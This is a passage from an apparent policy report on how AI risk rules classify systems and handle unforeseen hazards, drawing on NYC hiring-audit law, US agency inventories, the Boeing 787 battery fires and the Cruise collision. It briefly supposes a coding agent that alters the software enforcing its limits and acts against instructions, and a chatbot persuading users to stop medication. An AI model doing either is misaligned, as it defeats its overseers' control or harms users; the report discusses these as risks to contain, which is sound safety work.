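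Sixteen of these institutions objected in July 2026 in their *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026). They explain that an institution receives the request for arbitration, helps set up the tribunal and manages the costs, but the arbitrators decide the case. They want the high-risk label to apply to the tools arbitrators use to decide cases, not to the institution's administrative software. They also point out that the draft already leaves out bodies that administer the courts without judging cases.

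The institutions would benefit from this change, but their argument is convincing, and they do not ask to exempt the arbitrators' own tools. Their distinction is still unclear in some cases. The International Chamber of Commerce, one of the sixteen, reviews arbitrators' draft awards and may point out issues of substance. If it used AI to find those issues, it would be hard to call the software purely administrative.

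It is also uncertain which tasks make arbitration software high-risk. *Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025) treats proofreading as clearly outside the high-risk class and core decision-making as clearly inside it. It describes a "vast grey area" between the two that includes legal research, drafting and summaries, all of which can affect how an arbitrator understands the case.

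The Commission can settle the question about institutions once, in a sentence everyone can read. Kaplow claimed this advantage for rules. The question about summaries is harder to settle, because one arbitrator may use a summary to find the right page while another reads only the summary. An impact test would also have to account for this difference in use.

### New York's law on hiring software

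The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Like rules that list covered uses, the law names a use, but it adds a test of influence, covering only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in Fleischer-Black, *NYC AI Audit Law*).

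The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the software's score 30 per cent of the weight in a decision, and the interview and work experience 35 per cent each, the law does not apply. It would apply if the employer moved ten points from the interview to the score. Many recruiters never write down such weights, and applicants can't see them.

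*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by failing to publish an audit. They might not use such software, or might not give it enough weight for the law to apply. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that a missing audit can't establish a breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If the law covered 10 per cent of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean that nearly half of those covered had complied, but if it covered 60 per cent, the same 18 audits would mean that only about 8 per cent had.

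The published audits are also hard to interpret. Auditors divide the rate at which the software selects members of each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the audits reported ratios above that. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law didn't apply and published nothing.

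New York City can investigate an employer that wrongly considers itself exempt, so *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) overstates the law when it calls employers' discretion over coverage "unfettered". The word may better describe enforcement. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little checking on its own initiative. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

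RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city had missed, while the city had found one. These figures come from a compliance website and deserve some caution. If they are right, two public bodies reached very different results on the same companies. But the figures concern compliance in general, so they don't show how often the two bodies disagreed about coverage.

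Employers have published more audits since the first study. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024, but nobody knows how many should have been published.

### High-impact uses in US agencies

The impact test for US federal agencies depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies classed 12 per cent of the about 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The year before, under somewhat different criteria, about 16 per cent fell into the equivalent categories.

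Part of the fall in the high-impact share comes from a change in NASA's reporting, so not all of it is evidence of a laxer test. NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18 the year before, because it began to report research projects it had previously left out. It classed only one of the 425 as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent.

The differences between agencies are harder to interpret. GovExec (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services has the largest inventory but classed very few of its uses as high-impact. Perhaps Veterans Affairs runs more AI in direct patient care, or perhaps its officials are more cautious. The totals don't show which explanation is right, because the two departments classified different cases.

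Individual entries raise the same problem. The veterans' department classes a tool for summarising clinical data as high-impact. Under Kupor's guidance on federal hiring, a tool that summarises job applications generally isn't high-impact if the official reads the underlying documents. Both classifications may be correct, but a reader of the inventory can't check how closely a doctor or official reads the original records.

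In 2025 agencies decided that 110 AI uses they had been required to presume high-impact were not high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She considers this definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Agencies could answer that question more consistently, but the rules would then also cover many systems with little influence on the result.

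Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the safety requirements, and some removed the high-impact label from particular uses. They may have been correcting earlier mistakes or trying to avoid the work, and the inventory alone can't show which.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. An agency running a federal version of Deployment A might therefore never list the assistant by name unless somebody noticed that it was ranking patients.

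GAO, the audit office of Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the earlier AI inventories of 15 of 20 federal agencies. Its examples were missing information and systems that turned out not to be AI, so they are evidence about record-keeping more than about classification. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

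### Lists, impact tests and self-classification

This evidence doesn't show that lists produce more consistent answers than impact tests. The EU studies found many clear cases but also a substantial number of unclear ones. The US figures show large differences between agencies but don't establish which agencies were right. The two kinds of test also overlap. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to the provider or deployer, and the US rules include a list of presumed uses.

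Self-classification is a weakness under both, because the organisation that decides whether a system is covered usually saves money by deciding that it isn't. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate that compliance would cost a firm with 50 employees between 216,000 and 319,000 euros for one high-risk product in the first year. If a small firm misclassifies a system to avoid the requirements, the AI Act limits the fine to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is lower. For a firm with a turnover of five million euros, the maximum would be 150,000 euros, less than the estimated cost of complying. An authority can also order the firm to correct the product or stop selling it, which may worry the firm more than the fine.

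Self-interest does not explain everything, though. The appliedAI reviewers had nothing to gain from how they classified any given start-up, but they still couldn't classify 69 of them. In 2023, appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. New York's figures are consistent with employers in doubt doing the opposite, but they don't prove it.

The schemes differ in what an outsider can learn when an organisation decides that the rules do not apply:

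| Situation | Who decides first | What the decision leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| New York employer considers its tool exempt | The employer | No public record |
| EU provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption | The provider | Written reasons and an entry in the EU database |
| EU provider believes its system is not on the list | The provider | No entry in the database |
| US agency rules out a presumed high-impact use | An agency official | Written reasons and a public summary |

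Critics could question the 110 American decisions because the agencies had to disclose them. In New York, researchers found no comparable disclosures. A list can therefore be useful even when its wording is unclear, because it identifies when an organisation has to explain itself.

### Making classifications easier to check

Registration is the easiest remedy. New York could require every large employer that uses hiring software to publish either an audit or a short statement of why the law doesn't apply. Many of the 373 employers without an audit would then have published a reason that others could check. The EU's register can still miss systems, because a provider claiming an exemption registers only if it accepts that its system has a listed use. A provider that reads the list too narrowly won't register.

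Worked examples help people who want to classify correctly. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, users opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. In *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the law firm Freshfields calls the examples in the Commission's draft guidelines useful. But an example can be wrong or too broad. The arbitration dispute began partly because the Commission had named arbitration institutions as an example of a dispute resolution body. Drafters should therefore test their examples on people who know the field, as the Commission did by holding a consultation.

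An authority could give advance rulings on cases that no example settles. Tax authorities in many countries tell a company how they will treat a planned transaction and are then bound by the answer. An AI authority could do the same for a product and publish the ruling without the firm's trade secrets, so that others could rely on the reasoning. Only 6 of the 67 employees who used the questionnaire alone opened an expert's contact details, but the group rated having an expert available as the most helpful kind of support. This suggests that a ruling service might receive a manageable number of requests, though one company's employees are weak evidence for that. A ruling would be reliable only if the firm described its product accurately, and it should lapse if the use changes.

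Outside review is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with dishonest or careless answers. The authority does not have to check everyone. If one in 20 decisions to stay outside the rules is wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, though the reviewers still have to recognise it. The Comptroller's findings in New York suggest that they may not. To measure how reliable the reviewers are, the authority could have two of them assess some of the same cases separately and calculate their kappa. Canada could do this fairly easily, because two reviewers could each fill in the government's questionnaire for the same system and compare the impact levels.

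Reviewers who look only at past decisions would still miss Deployment A, because nobody at the hospital ever decided whether the rules covered ranking patients. They would also have to check some offices that have reported nothing.

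## How standards cope with hazards their authors did not know

An authority can classify a system correctly and still miss how it will hurt someone. With the spinal injections of 1947, doctors knew that such injections could do serious harm, but nobody knew that disinfectant could seep into cracked ampoules.

Hazards can be unfamiliar to different degrees. Engineers may know a hazard from one setting and overlook it in another. Makers of phones and electric cars had trouble with lithium-ion batteries before Boeing put large ones in its 787 airliner. A familiar technology can also fail in a new way. Pulling over after a collision is normally right for a driverless taxi, but in 2023 one operated by Cruise did so with a woman trapped underneath. In the case of the cracked ampoules, nobody had described the hazard at all.

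| Surprise | List of covered uses | Impact test | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard in a new setting (787 battery) | Covers aircraft | Covers the battery, because a fire in flight can kill | Shows that evidence from other settings may not apply |
| Known technology failing in a new way (Cruise taxi) | Covers driverless cars | Covers the taxi | Little help, since the taxi was on an ordinary city street |
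| Hazard nobody had described (ampoules) | Covers injections | Covers injections | Helps only if the approval happens to exclude storage in disinfectant |

A list or an impact test would have brought all three under a standard, but neither would have revealed the hazard. An operating domain has an advantage here because it forbids any conditions the applicant did not declare. If the approval for the anaesthetic had allowed only dry storage, a hospital that obeyed it would have been safe without knowing why. But the approval would have forbidden many harmless ways of storing ampoules, and it would not have protected against a hazard within the declared conditions.

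### Harm without a broken part

Older car standards, chiefly ISO 26262, deal with faults such as a broken wire or a sensor that stops working. But an automated car can also cause a crash while every part works as designed, for example when low sun dazzles its camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard's subject as unreasonable risk from inadequate functions, limited performance or foreseeable misuse, without a system fault.

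The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car brakes for a cyclist at dusk, as it did in tests | Low sun hides pedestrians from the camera |
| Unknown | The car meets a strangely shaped lorry and recognises it | The car takes another strange lorry for a bridge and drives on |

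Manufacturers try to shrink both hazardous groups. Once they know about a hazardous scenario, they can improve the software, add a sensor or narrow the operating domain, and then test again. They search for unknown ones by driving long distances on varied roads, running randomised simulations and studying other companies' accidents. Each discovery moves a scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known one, so a growing list of known problems can be a sign that the search is working.

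A search for hazards can also start from the technology's weaknesses. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, do this for the neural networks that interpret a car's camera images. They consider five weaknesses, including poor performance on unfamiliar data and high confidence in impossible results, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air. For each weakness, they describe a hazard and rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car would be in that situation and whether a driver could still prevent the harm.

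This method can identify "failure to detect objects in unseen conditions" as a hazard even if nobody knows which objects the car will miss. The resulting safety goal, to detect objects reliably in unseen scenarios, is sensible but very hard to test. Pavlitska and colleagues worked through the method on paper and did not compare the results with accidents. They also point out that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention neural networks, whereas UL 4600 addresses some of the problems these networks pose.

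### Estimating how much is still unknown

A manufacturer can't count the hazards it hasn't found, but it can estimate how often it will meet new ones. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. After recording n events and sorting them into types, the chance that the next event belongs to a type not seen before is roughly

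number of types seen exactly once ÷ n.

Suppose a fleet of cars has recorded 50,000 unusual situations, and 100 types have occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual situation is of a new type is about 100/50,000, or 1 in 500. If the cars behaved dangerously in five of those 100 types, the chance that the next unusual situation is both new and dangerous is about 1 in 10,000. A fleet that meets 1,000 unusual situations a day would then meet a new danger about every ten days, and a fleet ten times as large would meet one about every day. So the unknown hazardous group could be small enough for a trial but too large for a national service.

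The estimate applies only to the conditions in which the fleet collected its data, so the company would need new data before expanding to a snowy city. It also depends on somebody recognising that a situation is unusual. If a car's software misclassifies a strange collision as an ordinary one, it may never flag the event for an engineer.

Another method estimates how many hazards remain unfound by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it has also found 60 per cent of all the hazards, the total is about 50. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four remain.

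But two teams that learned from the same textbook will tend to find and miss the same hazards, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method is therefore least reliable for hazards that nobody has described. The manufacturer can improve it somewhat by including people with different experience, such as firefighters who have worked at crash scenes.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

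Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in 2003. In September 2004 it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, no large passenger aircraft had yet carried such batteries as permanent, rechargeable equipment. The FAA concluded that its existing battery rules did not address them adequately.

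Under US aviation law, if a "novel" or "unusual" design feature makes the ordinary rules inadequate, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The FAA's local certification office drafts them with the manufacturer's participation. For the 787 batteries, the FAA proposed nine conditions in April 2007, and they took effect that November. The aircraft also needed special conditions on 13 other subjects.

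The FAA correctly identified the main danger as thermal runaway, in which a battery cell heats itself faster and faster until it vents hot gas or catches fire. It had noted in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to this than older types. The second special condition required a design that ruled out such self-sustaining increases in temperature or pressure.

Boeing then had to show that the battery met the conditions. It classed smoke with fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous, and required the probability of smoke to be below 1 in 10 million. It also assumed that if one of the battery's eight cells short-circuited internally, the overheating would not spread to the others. This assumption was based largely on a single test in November 2006, when the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell of a prototype. The cell smoked and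 its neighbours became warmer, but none of them vented.

The test conditions differed from those in service. The battery case was ungrounded, meaning it had no electrical connection to the aircraft's frame, and the test took place well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C. Japanese investigators later repeated the experiment three times, twice with the battery grounded and once without. The overheating spread only in the grounded tests. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that it was inappropriate to omit an internal short-circuit test from the safety assessment based on a test that did not reproduce the aircraft's configuration.

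Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this on about 14,000 similar GS Yuasa cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. That sample may have been large enough to support the prediction. If each cell had run continuously for three years (an invented figure), they would have accumulated about 370 million hours. By the rule of three, the failure rate would be below 1 in 120 million hours for a cell and 1 in 15 million for a battery of eight. But the industrial record is weak evidence about an aircraft battery unless the two kinds of cell work under similar conditions. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the conditions, even though only the aircraft cells go through repeated changes of altitude.

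On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found the battery on fire. The passengers had already left, but one firefighter suffered minor injuries. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after the same model of battery failed. The worldwide fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. That is about one failure every 26,000 hours, or about 385 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been correct, the chance of two or more failures so early would have been about 1 in 74,000.

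The FAA grounded the American 787s on the day of the second failure. Investigators established that a short circuit inside a cell had started the Boston fire, but never found out what caused the short circuit. Boeing redesigned the battery anyway, insulating the cells from one another and enclosing the battery in steel, with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. This protects people even if a cell fails for an unknown reason. The aircraft could return to service from April 2013. In January 2014 a cell vented in a redesigned battery on a parked 787 in Tokyo, but the other cells did not.

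The special conditions covered the right hazard, but nobody made sure that each condition had a suitable test. The NTSB recommended that FAA engineers trace each condition to the assumptions, design requirements and tests that are supposed to satisfy it. If they had done so in this case, they would probably have noticed that Boeing had no requirement, and therefore no test, for a battery with one cell in thermal runaway.

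### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. Until then, the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It stopped after hitting her, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, so it then pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi dragged the woman 20 feet (about six metres), causing severe injuries. She survived.

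Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The engineers who programmed this response were presumably thinking of a scrape with another vehicle, which would leave nobody under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises three errors that led the car to pull over in the wrong situation. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and miscalculated its own position.

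All three errors were in what the software concluded from its data, so this is the kind of accident that ISO 21448 is meant to prevent. A test programme could easily have included a person under a stationary car and a side impact, but never the two together. With 200 kinds of event, there are 19,900 possible pairs, most of which are not worth testing.

A manufacturer that chooses a safer default can protect people without testing every combination. For example, the car could be required to stay where it is after a collision if it has lost track of a person who was nearby. Nobody would have to foresee how the person disappeared. The default could also create danger, such as by leaving the car on a railway crossing, so a remote operator would need to be able to move it after checking that nobody was underneath. In Deployment A, the hospital could similarly have a nurse read every letter that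 the assistant finds unclear, whatever the reason.

The evidence about the accident comes largely from Cruise's own inquiry. Koopman (2024), an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, bases his analysis on the inquiry's two reports, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical study by the consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the review contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The technical findings are somewhat easier to trust because they reflect badly on the company that paid for them.

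Cruise also made it harder for regulators to learn from the accident. It initially told some of them that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that the car had then dragged her. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

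### A closed set of catastrophes and the EU's open search

Some AI laws specify which catastrophes developers must consider. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could reach the law's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage in a single incident and the model contributes in one of a few ways. These include helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress likewise limits its emergency power to three causes. Developers can prepare specific tests for a closed list like this, and courts can tell fairly easily whether a danger is on it.

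But suppose a popular chatbot persuades some lonely users to stop taking their medication. It might harm thousands of people one at a time without any single incident that injures more than 50. SB 53 would not require the developer to look for this danger as a catastrophic risk, even if the developer was well placed to find it.

The AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", without giving a complete list of them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a provider can do this. The code names four risks that every provider must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for others:

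1. It compiles possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on research, user monitoring, incidents and near misses, and warnings from the EU's AI Office.
2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. The code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that could create risk, such as access to tools, and warns that the lists are incomplete.
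3. It decides which of these risks are systemic and adds the four named ones.
4. For each, it writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. This may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The medication example would enter the process at the first step, since the code mentions public mental health, but it might not get past the third. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The search for risks is broad, but the provider decides which ones to keep and has an interest in keeping few. If smaller chatbots also persuade people to stop taking their medication, the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models and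 drop it.

The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour only when the provider is analysing a systemic risk it has already identified. Testers looking for unusual ways to manipulate voters may discover a different hazard, but only by luck. Independent evaluators could partly make up for this. Providers must generally give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

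The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign can show compliance by following it, while others must show compliance another way. The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the few providers with the most advanced models, so most of the 21 may never have to follow it. When the code was published in July 2025, the models covered by the chapter included OpenAI's o3, according to a statement by the code's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

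A signature doesn't show that a provider has searched seriously. The best evidence would be the reports that providers must send to the AI Office before a model goes on sale, which must describe how they looked for risks beyond the four. Providers publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a provider has ever added a fifth risk, or how many it considered and dropped. The AI Office could publish those numbers without revealing trade secrets.

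### Duties and powers for the unforeseen

A general safety duty can cover hazards that nobody has described. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". A similar duty would require the hospital in Deployment A to consider the dangers of ranking patients with an assistant. But it would not help the hospital find those dangers, and inspectors may investigate only after someone has been harmed.

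Special conditions are more specific and apply before anyone uses the product. An AI authority could ask developers to declare features its rules do not cover, then write requirements for each system individually. For Deployment B, that feature might be the coding agent's ability to change the software that enforces its limits. The main difficulty is speed, since the FAA took more than three years from Boeing's first announcement to issue the final conditions. That was tolerable because the 787 did not receive approval until 2011, but an AI developer may release several models in that time. The authority could issue provisional conditions within weeks and revise them later if it employed enough experts.

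Incident reporting can't prevent the first accident, but it may prevent the next one. The EU code sets short deadlines for a first report once a provider learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
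| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Samwald and colleagues point out that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone realises a serious incident has occurred. So providers need to keep records before anything goes wrong. A short reporting deadline is not always enough, though. The second 787 battery failed only nine days after the first, when the FAA already knew about the Boston fire and had announced a review. The Cruise case shows that a prompt report can also mislead if it leaves out the most important fact.

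Staged release limits how many people a new hazard can reach before somebody notices it. If an unknown fault causes harm once in 10,000 uses, a first stage of 30,000 uses has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it and would lead to about three injuries. Releasing the product for three million uses straight away would lead to about 300. However, a fault that causes harm once in a million uses would have only a 3 per cent chance of showing up in the first stage. Harm that develops slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, could also appear after the developer has moved to the next stage. Staged release also cannot prevent harm that occurs during testing, before the product is released, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

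An authority with the power to suspend or recall a product can act before it understands what went wrong. The FAA grounded the 787 when nobody knew why the batteries had failed, and California stopped Cruise's driverless cars three months before the company released its technical report. A suspension over a false alarm wastes money, so the authority needs a clear procedure for lifting it. These powers also work only if the product can still be stopped. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The EU code gives delaying the publication of weights as an example of a safety measure.

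Scheduled revisions require someone to review a rule even when no accident has drawn attention to it. Under the EU code, a provider must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months and generally update the report on its most capable models every six months. Without a deadline, revisions can be delayed. An expert committee gave the FAA an improved version of its guidance on aircraft safety assessments in 2002, and the agency had still not formally issued it when the NTSB published its report in 2014, although Boeing had used the draft. A deadline doesn't guarantee a thorough review, because a provider can meet it by updating the document's date and changing little else.

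Most of these methods work only after somebody notices a problem. The redesigned 787 battery suggests a complementary approach, which is to suppose that an important assumption is wrong and limit the damage. The aerospace guideline ARP 4754 recommends this as one way to deal with assumptions that could seriously reduce safety if mistaken. In Deployment B, the developer could assume that the coding agent will at some point act against instructions for a reason nobody predicted. The developer could then keep backups that the agent can't reach, and limit how many computers it can use without a person's approval. These precautions would also help against a hazard that nobody had described, unless it could defeat them too.

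### Would open-ended duties punish firms with hindsight?

Companies can fairly object that a danger looks obvious after an accident. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for extra protection against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought the flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who knew the flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying for the protection. An instruction meant to counter this hindsight bias made no significant difference. If judges and regulators react the same way, a firm could take every reasonable precaution and still lose its case.

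A closed list would protect firms from this, but not the victims of unlisted hazards. Courts already have a better approach, judging a firm by the knowledge of the time, as in the spinal injection case. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), British textile workers had suffered hearing damage at noise levels that an official 1972 code treated as broadly acceptable. The UK Supreme Court held by a majority that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when official thinking changed. Two large companies that had understood the risk earlier had to act sooner. Under an open-ended duty, courts can therefore take account of what a firm knew, and a published standard can give firms some protection while knowledge is still developing.

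The 787 investigation shows how to criticise a decision without relying on hindsight. The draft guidance that Boeing used during approval already advised extra caution where data could not fully justify an important assumption. Anyone who read Boeing's assessment before the first flight could have asked why one nail test was enough, and that criticism would be just as valid if no battery had caught fire. But it would be unfair to blame Boeing for failing to predict the exact cause of the short circuit, which the investigators could not find.

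Firms might also respond to an open-ended duty by searching less, because each hazard they write down could become evidence against them. Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by separating investigation from punishment. US law bars courts from using the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, and under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Such protection should not cover concealment. A regulator could be lenient with a firm that searched properly and missed a hazard, but severe with one that found a hazard and kept quiet.

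To tell whether a provider missed a hazard or ignored it, the regulator needs records from before the accident. Under the EU code, providers are expected to explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. A provider that writes this down before release can later show what it knew and why it went ahead. The same document will be evidence against a provider that identified a serious hazard, did nothing about it and released the model anyway.

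## Failures that physical inspection and testing do not reveal

Inspecting a valve can reveal rust, but not a wrong number in the program that controls it. Engineers faced this problem when computers began to replace simpler equipment in safety functions, and the methods they developed still shape how standards treat software.

### Wear and design faults

A random hardware failure comes from physical decay. Nobody can predict which valve will stick next, but if 20 of 1,000 identical valves stuck last year, the operator can expect about 2 per cent to stick this year. The operator can then replace valves early or install a second valve beside each one.

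A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, the specification or the way people operate the system, and it happens again whenever the same conditions recur. In an overview of its main safety standard, the international electrical standards body IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. If a programmer types 26 instead of 2.6, every copy of the program will fail on every vessel, and adding a second computer that runs the same program won't help. Even 1,000 hours without a failure may show only that the pressure never reached 2.6 bar.

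The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44 per cent of them, design and implementation in 15 per cent, and installation in 6 per cent. Almost two-thirds of the primary causes were therefore present before anyone used the system. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, but they point to a limit of testing, because a test that compares a system with its specification can't reveal that the specification is wrong.

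### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

The international standard IEC 61508 deals with electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), depending on how much the function has to reduce the risk. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture slides, give the target failure rates:

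| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use | Typical function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Shutting down an industrial process |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Shutting down an industrial process |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Sealing off an oil well |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Railway signalling |

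Suppose an unprotected hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that fails once in every 80 times it is needed would reduce this to about one death every 800 years and would fall within SIL 1.

For hardware, engineers can use measured failure rates to calculate whether a design meets its target. This does not work for software, according to an IEC explanation reprinted in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*. Programs do not decay, so all their failures are systematic, and engineers generally have to judge the precautions against such failures qualitatively. Testing alone is not a practical substitute at SIL 4, the highest level, for which *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a figure of 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years on one machine.

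IEC 61508 therefore requires increasingly strict development methods for software. Developers choose from checklists of techniques for specifying, programming and testing. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, has levels from A to D. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces an ISO 26262 table that recommends "graceful degradation", in which a failing system gives up less important functions to protect safety. The recommendation becomes strong from level C. The table strongly recommends running independent software in parallel only at level D.

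A software integrity level therefore mainly describes how carefully people developed the program. Lundteigen and Rausand defend this approach because a numerical reliability target would mostly cover hardware and miss mistakes in specification and programming. Careful methods probably prevent dangerous mistakes, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of methods.

### When software learns its behaviour

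A reviewer who reads the valve program can find the 26 and correct it. The developers of a machine-learning model choose its structure, data and training goal, but training then sets millions of numbers that no reviewer can read in this way. Khlaaf's point that design fixes only how a model learns therefore also undermines the older methods, which assume that developers determine what a system does by designing and building it. A review of the training code can confirm that training ran as planned, but not that the model has learned to recognise pedestrians rather than the pavements they usually walk on.

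Khlaaf also points out that many established techniques, such as mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, had no equivalent for trained models when she wrote in 2023. She would still apply the older methods to the ordinary software around a model. In one case she cites, an invalid number in such software caused uncontrolled acceleration. She would extend scrutiny of the model itself to the origin and history of its training data.

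An earlier study, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), reached a somewhat more optimistic conclusion. ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, and the study found that a significant part of those for individual software units still applied directly to machine learning. However, most of the strongly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower integrity levels. This largely supports Khlaaf, because developers would have the least help where a failure is most dangerous.

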